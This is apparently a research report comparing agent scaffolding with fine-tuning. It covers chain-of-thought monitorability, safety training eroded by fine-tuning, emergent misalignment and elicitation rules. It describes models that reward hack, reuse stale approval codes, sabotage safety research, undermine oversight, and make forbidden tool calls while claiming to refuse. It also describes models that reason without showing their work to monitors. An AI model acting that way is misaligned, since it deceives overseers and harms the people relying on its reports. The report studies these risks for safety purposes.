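Cotton-Barratt also considered whether the bitter lesson, the tendency of general methods that use more computation to win, would make readable scaffolds obsolete. With enough optimisation, a scaffold might stop making sense to people, or its parts might exchange messages in something more efficient than English. Cotton-Barratt found this worrying but not decisive, for several reasons:

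- Language models could propose new scaffolds in readable form. Their knowledge of which structures tend to work might even make this search faster than one that allowed every possible scaffold.
- Researchers could require scaffolds to stay readable and accept some loss of performance.
- If agents developed a language of their own, people could maintain tools to translate it.
- If an AI system's thoughts became too advanced for people, a slightly weaker system could audit it, and a still weaker one could audit that, until people could follow the result.

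The first of these has largely come true. GEPA, AHE, Meta-Harness and PRISM all use a language model to write new prompts or code, so each edit starts out as something a person can read. The last is much more speculative, because one unreliable step would undermine every audit that builds on it.

### What developers did instead

Developers have since done both things Cotton-Barratt advised against. They train models to succeed at whole tasks, and they search automatically for scaffolds that score well on fixed sets of tasks.

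OpenAI had begun training in this way before the argument appeared. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He writes that such models can now operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. DeepSeek, Kuaishou and Cursor also run RL inside complete agent loops.

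Cotton-Barratt hoped that developers might agree not to select for agency because explicit scaffolding was a good substitute. But in the machine-learning competitions described earlier, a strong model that directed its own work in one long session did at least as well as the same model in scaffolds that prescribed a search. A developer who kept the planning in the scaffold might therefore give up performance. This weakens a practical part of Cotton-Barratt's case, though it doesn't show that the claims about safety were wrong.

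When scaffold code prescribes each stage, a reviewer can read the plan before the agent starts, but when the model directs its own work, the plan exists only in what the model writes during the run and in computation that nobody sees. Moving a scaffold's procedures into the model's weights, as EvoIn does, also makes them harder to review, because learned behavior replaces instructions that people could read.

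#### Did scaffold search hide anything?

AHE searched repeatedly on one fixed set of tasks, which is close to what Cotton-Barratt warned about. None of the scaffold studies described earlier tested whether such a search had produced hidden goals. Ding and colleagues found hidden shortcuts, including the rule for spotting correct answers on LiveMath and the household program that never called the model. These shortcuts served only to score well, so they weren't hidden goals, but they show that a search can add behaviour its users never wanted.

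Ding and colleagues could find and remove the shortcuts because they were in the prompts and code, but deleting a line can't remove a shortcut that a model learned in training.

A scaffold search also usually involves much less selection than RL. Picking the best of 40 scaffolds by score alone conveys at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, about what succeeds. An RL run with 24,000 rollouts, each marked pass or fail, can convey up to 24,000 bits. The optimiser in a scaffold search learns more than the scores convey because it also reads detailed records of the runs, but it has to write whatever it learns into the scaffold.

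### Inspecting an edit and inspecting a weight change

When the expense firm raises the limit in the hook from £50 to £75, ordinary version-control software shows the change as one line, with its author and date. A reviewer can see that the rule now applies to every claim above £75, test it on a few examples, and restore the old line if something goes wrong.

If the firm fine-tunes the model instead, it can also calculate exactly what changed by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, but the result is a very long list of numbers. Even the small LoRA matrices in the earlier example hold 65,536 numbers for each weight matrix they adapt, and no single number represents the spending limit.

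| Activity | Scaffold edit | Weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing before release | Read the text or code, then test the system | Test behaviour and examine the model's internal activity |
| Monitoring during use | Check tool calls and messages between parts, and block some actions | Check the model's actions and written reasoning |
| Investigating an incident | Repeat the run with one part removed | Repeat the run with an earlier version of the model |

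The difference in ease of oversight is smallest during use, because a fine-tuned model also runs in a scaffold. The scaffold can record every prompt and tool call, and a hook can block an action, no matter who trained the model.

#### Testing a trained model

The usual way to examine a weight change is to give the old and new models the same prompts and compare their answers. The number of tests limits what this can establish. If a model fails a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

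$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance of seeing no errors in n test cases falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. If the tuned expense model handles 300 test claims without an error, the firm can be fairly confident that its failure rate on similar claims is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 claims without an error. Neither result applies to kinds of claim missing from the test.

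A reviewer could start with the answers to the prompts where the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is highest. But the reviewer can't tell from a high value whether the change is good or bad.

Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict something about its behaviour, such as whether an answer will be unsafe. Researchers can also compare a model's internal circuits before and after training, as *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* did to study what the model had kept. These methods can help explain a weight change, but they don't produce a list of rules that a reviewer can approve or reject.

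A firm can undo fine-tuning by restoring the old weights or removing the LoRA matrices. This discards everything the model learned in that training run. If the tuned model has become better at categorising claims but worse at requesting approval, the firm can't undo only the second change. It has to train again with different data or correct the fault in the scaffold.

#### Readable does not mean predictable

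People can also misjudge scaffold edits, especially changes to written instructions. A reviewer may understand the instruction "confirm the category of every claim" but not foresee that it will become a nuisance once the model improves.

Language models are also poor at predicting these effects. AHE's agent failed to predict most of the tasks its own edits would break, and many of the changes proposed in the VACE experiment lowered the validation score. A reviewer can see what changed by reading an edit, but still has to test it to find out what the change does.

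A scaffold's size also affects how easy it is to oversee. One person can read all of Mini-SWE-Agent's code in an afternoon, but a product as large as Claude Code is much harder to review. A firm that lets an optimiser rewrite its scaffold every night could soon have more edits than its staff can check. The firm could make review easier by limiting each edit to one change and requiring a stated reason, as HarnessCompass does in part.

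### How much written reasoning reveals

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it acts or answers. Developers produced today's reasoning models largely through fine-tuning with RL, so training an agent doesn't necessarily make it unreadable. Cotton-Barratt's contrast was too sharp in this respect.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They describe the method as promising but imperfect, and warn that developers could lose it through training and design choices. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor with access to the reasoning does better in practical settings than one that sees only the agent's actions. It also found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning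 was usually easier to monitor.

Suppose the expense agent submits a £70 dinner with last month's approval code. A reviewer who sees only its actions might think the claim is correct, since the approval field is filled in. If the reviewer can also see reasoning such as "this code is from an earlier claim, but the form will accept it", they can catch the problem before the claim goes through.

But ordinary RL does not reward the model for describing its thinking accurately. It reinforces whatever reasoning appears in a successful rollout, so the text only has to help the model reach a good answer, or at least not hinder it. The text can do that while leaving out things a reviewer would want to know.

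#### Better models need to write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a reviewer: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains when asked to. Testing for these abilities measures that usefulness only indirectly, since a model may have an ability and not use it in ordinary work.

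The ability to solve problems without writing improved as base models, which have had only their initial training, became better at predicting text. OpenAI measures prediction by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without writing.

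This result weakens Cotton-Barratt's premise that a model can do little new thinking in a single pass. It also affects firms that never fine-tune, because the developer's initial training determines a frozen model's perplexity. An agent built entirely by scaffolding therefore has whatever ability its model has to reason without writing. People can still read the plans and messages in the scaffold, but these may contain less of the thinking behind them.

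draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, in which the network repeats some of its computation before producing a token. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe Astra reasons less in visible text. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

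*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people monitor leading models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

#### Training can push either way

The effect of fine-tuning on written reasoning is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning, which it considered good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. In its November 2026 study, however, OpenAI found that RL and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

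These findings can both be true. The November study's claim is that RL can increase control, not that it always does, and the result may depend on the tasks, the rewards and the data. A developer therefore needs to check after each training run whether the reasoning is still as informative as before.

Fine-tuning can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning provides information about its own output. The usual measure of this is mutual information:

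$$I(R;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

X is the prompt, R is the reasoning and Y is the output. H is uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives how much a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do falls when they read the reasoning.

Suppose the expense agent requests approval for half of a set of doubtful dinners and submits the rest. A reviewer who sees only the receipts and can't predict which dinners the agent will submit has one bit of uncertainty about each. If reading the agent's reasoning lets the reviewer predict its choice correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provided about 0.53 bits of information. A stock phrase such as "I will handle this claim according to policy" would provide no information about the choice.

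The method improved monitoring of all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning of models without this damage. The training needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so a developer can keep the monitor as an independent check.

An agent's written reasoning can predict its next action without giving the real reason for it. The agent might write "I will submit this claim without approval" but not explain why. Reviewers who need the reason would still have to test the agent, for example by changing one detail of the claim and seeing whether its decision changes.

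A scaffold can help people oversee a system by giving separate steps to separate calls. If one call writes a plan and a fresh call carries it out, the second receives only the text the scaffold passes on, so a reviewer can read everything that went between them. This doesn't reveal how the first call arrived at the plan, and splitting the work may lower performance. The split is most useful just before an action the firm can't undo, such as paying a claim.

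## What does each do to a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless, and the change stays in the weights. Scaffolding does not change the weights, but a model with tools may carry out requests that it would refuse in conversation.

Safety training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. Later fine-tuning changes the same weights that safety training adjusted. Developers have taught and tested refusals mostly in conversation, so what the model learned may not fully carry over to an agent that acts through tools.

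### Harmless data can reduce refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers gave two models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to rate each response for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used general dataset, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

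The researchers suggest two possible causes: the model may forget its safety training, as it can forget other abilities, or training examples in which it always helps may teach it to help with every request.

Training for agent tasks has a similar effect. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on web browsing or code writing, using no harmful examples. The table shows results before and after training for four of their eight combinations of model and task.

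| Model and task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

In all eight combinations, the trained model completed more harmful tasks, and in six it refused fewer. Some of the increase is probably just due to greater skill. Qwen refused more web tasks after training, yet completed four times as many harmful ones. Skill is a less likely explanation for Llama's results with code, because its success on harmless tasks did not change.

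### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. It apparently also mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user.

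In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it when they trained models on other data, such as wrong advice on health or car maintenance. It also appeared when reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

Researchers propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its initial training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen a character that gives such answers, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. As evidence, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the behaviour of models that fine-tuning had misaligned.

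#### How common is it?

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked because the results were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

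Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times. Of the 12, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both among the largest, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both of two repeated runs. GPT-4o also showed the effect.

Model size may matter less with other training data. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so a firm can't assume that a small model is immune.

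### When training rewards cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, as the expense agent would if it learned to get claims accepted by entering old approval codes.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, write that this misalignment included sabotaging safety research. They reproduced the broad effect in Llama-3.3-70B using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt also hinted at how to cheat, which makes this a harsher setting than most firms would create.

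The effect can be narrower. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but showed no broad misalignment on their main test.

Supervised data can also teach a model to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that when 1% of the examples showed reward hacking, the model learned to do it, and the behavior resurfaced in later RL. A firm that trains on records of its agent's successful runs should therefore check whether the agent cheated in any of them.

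#### Can earlier training protect a model?

Anthropic's most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model can then cheat without learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still cheated but were otherwise about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. They note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

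Teaching the same idea before RL increased misalignment. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model's answers reflected that view when it was asked about reward hacking, but after RL its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

Training a model to follow written principles has also given only partial protection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on programming tasks when RL rewarded cheating. However, it continued to cheat less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in the RL training.

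### The same model as chatbot and agent

A model can become less cautious without any change to its weights. *AgentHarm* (2024) found that GPT-4o refused 72.7% of harmful requests when they needed only a written answer, but 50.0% when the model had to carry them out with tools.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version with tools. Simple code checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or skipping an authorisation. The last three columns of the table cover only requests that a model refused in chat.

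| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | With a neutral prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low rate offers limited reassurance because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the tools themselves.

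Gupta and colleagues also identified internal activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it prevented some unsafe tool calls, but mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

A model may refuse a request in its message but still carry it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models and found cases in all of them where the agent made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in its final message. A reviewer who read only that message would think the agent had not carried out the request.

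#### Is it the scaffold or the tools?

A scaffold can leave a model's safety almost unchanged. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

A third scaffold, which split each question among several model calls, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, and changing a question's format can by itself move scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. The effect also varied by model. On the flattery test, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

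These tests included no harmful requests, so they don't contradict the results with tools. Together, the studies suggest that the opportunity to act matters more than the scaffold itself.

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request also doesn't necessarily help with it. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna without a scaffold explicitly refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests but gave successful harmful answers to only 2.7%. Many of its responses neither refused nor gave real help. With some scientific scaffolds, however, refusals fell and harmful answers increased sharply.

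### Text from outside

Tools bring in text that the firm did not write, such as web pages, e-mails and receipts. The scaffold puts this text in the same prompt as the firm's instructions, and the model may treat part of it as an instruction. Memory can carry the problem into later sessions by saving the text or a conclusion based on it.

Outside text can also reduce refusals when nobody intends harm. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found lower refusal rates on all four benchmarks once models could retrieve information. Adding safety instructions only partly reversed the drop.

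Examples in a prompt can produce a weaker form of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice led to misaligned answers 2 to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. Fine-tuning appears to be able to cause a broad change with material that is less obviously harmful.

### How long the change lasts

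If fine-tuning makes the expense agent less honest, the problem remains when the firm moves the model to a new scaffold. Every copy of the weights has it, and so may any model the firm trains from them. If bad examples in the prompt caused the problem instead, the firm can end it by deleting the examples and any saved notes that repeat them.

A temporary change can become permanent if the firm trains on the agent's records. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied training data from agents that had received harmful instructions. Models trained on these records were still misaligned even when the harmful actions had been removed. The study could not establish what in the records transmitted the misalignment, but possibilities include the choice and order of tool calls. Methods that train a scaffold's behaviour into the weights, such as context distillation, therefore need prompts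 free of harmful instructions as well as records free of visibly harmful actions.

### Repairs through training

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helps, but may not restore the original behaviour. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. All three rates are far above the model's 5.5% before fine-tuning.

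Stopping training earlier can prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at several points during training and looked for the last version with no significant misalignment. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, although one had learned only 75%. These versions could still have been slightly misaligned, and a firm would need a suitable test to know when to stop.

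Training on good examples afterwards can also look very effective. Wang and colleagues reduced the misaligned GPT-4o's rate to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such repairs can hide the problem. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original programming data.

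Diluting the bad data also left misalignment that standard questions rarely revealed. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Inoculation prompting also left some of this conditional misalignment in the supervised fine-tuning experiments. A firm should therefore test a tuned model on prompts that look like its training data as well as on general questions.

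### Repairs in the scaffold

A scaffold can restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Hahm and colleagues built an automated search for short pieces of text that make an agent refuse harmful tasks but still do harmless ones. The scaffold put this text at the start of each response for open models and added it to the prompt for closed models.

With this text, the fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69.5% of harmful programming tasks, up from 3.2% without it. Its success on harmless tasks fell from 83.9% to 79.0%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, raised refusals to 80.8% without further reducing success on harmless tasks. With WildGuard alone, the refusal rate was only 26.9%. These improvements last only while the scaffold includes the additions.

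Giving the agent an explicit way to refuse can also help. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, as plain tool-using agents, never refused harmful tasks from *AgentHarm*. With a safety-checking step and a refusal tool, they refused more than 90% of the tasks without further training. *AgentHarm* itself reported a 50.0% refusal rate for GPT-4o, probably because the two papers used different set-ups or counted refusals differently.

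The tasks that the GPT-4o agent still did not refuse had an average harm score of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for all tasks before the change. Since these were fewer than 10% of the harmful tasks, the average over all harmful tasks would be below about 0.07 if refused tasks count as zero. The change therefore prevented most of the harm, but the agent seems to have carried out the requests it failed to recognise as harmful.

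Permission checks don't depend on the model recognising harm. Cartagena and Teixeira used code that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from results. The code reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. Cartagena develops the enforcement software they used, so an independent test would be useful, though the result is what one would expect from code that filters a model's calls and results without changing the model.

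### Which risks belong to each method?

The particular risk of fine-tuning is a lasting change in behaviour that extends beyond the chosen task and may appear only with certain prompts. In a scaffold, a prompt, a saved note or a loss of context can change a model's behaviour even when its weights are sound. A fine-tuned agent faces both risks because it also runs in a scaffold.

Making a model more able to act creates other risks. With tools, it can carry out a harmful request as well as answer it, and both fine-tuning and scaffolding can make it better at completing the task. Limiting what the agent can do reduces these risks whichever method the firm used.

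Current experiments don't separate these effects well. Hahm and colleagues changed the weights of agents that already had tools, while Gupta and colleagues added tools to models with fixed weights. A better test would give the same harmful requests to an original and a fine-tuned model, each with and without tools. It would also include harmless tasks that need the same skills, to show how much of any increase in harm comes from greater ability and how much from weaker refusals.

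## How do evaluators and regulators treat each kind of change?

Safety testers try to anticipate both fine-tuning and scaffolding, because either can raise a model's abilities after release. The European Union's main test for modified models counts only training compute, so it covers very little fine-tuning and no scaffolding.

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The results apply only to that version of the model in the testers' scaffold. In the cost study described earlier, a better scaffold raised Gemma's accuracy on one kind of task from near zero to near perfect. If that had been a dangerous ability, a test in the original scaffold would have missed nearly all of it.

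### How much can later changes add?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate. They converted gains on different benchmarks into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute a similar model would need to do as well without the added technique. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute.

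The main example of scaffolding is LATS, which searches through possible actions, tests its code and reflects on failures. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with this scaffold beat GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from the scaffold was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS needed no training, but it used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

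Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the compute from the model's original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Its gain, equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times, comes from fine-tuning and scaffolding together, because it also needs its tools at test time.

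These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their own methods. Each gain also applies only to particular tasks, and Toolformer, for example, showed no significant gain in translation. The unit also doesn't make sense when a model can't do the task at all without a scaffold, since no amount of training gives a model access to laboratory equipment.

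#### Later estimates

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, puts the gain at 5 to 20 times the training compute. This estimate is so close to the 2023 figures that it may not be independent of them. Eli and Joel tried to predict further gains in the same unit in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork.

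According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a simple ReAct agent in late 2024. Historically, a new model in the simple scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

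METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got a different result with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. PulseAugur's summary, *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains*, reports that OpenAI's own post-training added 26 percentage points to the agents' performance, while METR's changes to prompts and tools produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Both results can be right, because one team's adjustments are a weaker test of scaffolding than the best scaffold from a whole field of competitors.

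A user can also raise a model's performance by letting it work for longer. *More compute, more capability* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) varied the number of tokens an agent could use on cybersecurity tasks. The length of task that a leading model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

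### Bringing out a model's full ability

In safety testing, elicitation means trying to find the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol lists better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. In its 2024 *Evals bounty*, the institute also offered to license other people's scaffolds.

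According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), testers can fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests, because a refusal may hide an ability, or to do better at the task they are testing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model without refusals is convenient because developers can use it to test many abilities. Fine-tuning for particular abilities takes a separate training run for each one. Both kinds of fine-tuning require access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can scaffold it but can't fine-tune it.

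How hard testers should try depends on which attackers they are worried about. The UK AI Security Institute considers an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. Testers might use ordinary prompts to represent a novice, but they would need the best available scaffold to represent a well-funded group.

Even careful testers can stop before they have found everything a model can do. One of the institute's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would have wrongly suggested that no model could. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though the company thought it unlikely that these tests had seriously underestimated its models.

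#### Leaving a margin

Later techniques may reveal more of a model's capabilities, so Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, applying protections before the model reaches the dangerous level. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached a threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger protections while failing most of its attempts.

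It is hard to know how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy called for one equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the right size with confidence.

### What developers' policies say

Policies at the three leading American developers cover scaffolding more consistently than fine-tuning.

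OpenAI's policy is the most specific. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, which METR quotes, testers use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They tailor the effort to the access an attacker would have, which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

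Google DeepMind says in version 3.0 of its framework that it tries to give models "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". The passage, as METR quotes it, does not mention fine-tuning.

Anthropic used to address both kinds of change explicitly. In its 2025 policy, it told testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and to consider what those attackers could achieve with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

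Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version requires a Risk Report every three to six months that includes the results of capability evaluations. Its rules for these reports do not mention scaffolding or fine-tuning, and Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations it will use. Anthropic's testers may still use both methods, but the policy no longer requires them to.

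#### When to test again

OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if offering fine-tuning for a model or releasing its weights makes the earlier assessment unreliable. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has important new abilities.

Such rules work best for changes that the developer makes itself. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends new tests after outside developments, such as the release of a new agent framework. This advice is harder to follow because new scaffolds appear constantly and few of them matter. A developer that retests regularly, as Anthropic does for its reports every few months, doesn't have to decide which scaffolds matter.

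### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to, among other things, document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. This raises the question of when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too.

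The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines it published in July of that year. The underlying test, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses compute:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

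Both quantities measure training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate how much the original model used, it compares its own compute with a fixed threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* puts this threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

In April 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third threshold. A company that crosses it has to document only its changes and new training data, not the whole model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

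The rule covers only companies that modify another company's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model.

#### Almost no fine-tuning reaches the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. If the firm in the earlier example trains a model with 9 billion weights on 3 million tokens of expense claims, it uses

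$$6 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{6}) \approx 1.6\times10^{17}$$

operations. That is about 200,000 times below the lower of the two fixed thresholds.

Even very large projects may fall short of the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Thomson Reuters trained an open Qwen model on 200 billion more tokens. Ignoring its later post-training, this would exceed the threshold only if Qwen had originally been trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens. An early Llama model had already been trained on about a trillion, according to Davidson and colleagues.

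The Commission intended most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold, to spare companies the paperwork. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities change. The fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed all used at most about 10% of the original training compute, yet several had gains above 20 on some tasks. The rule also does not account for safety training, which a short fine-tuning run can weaken.

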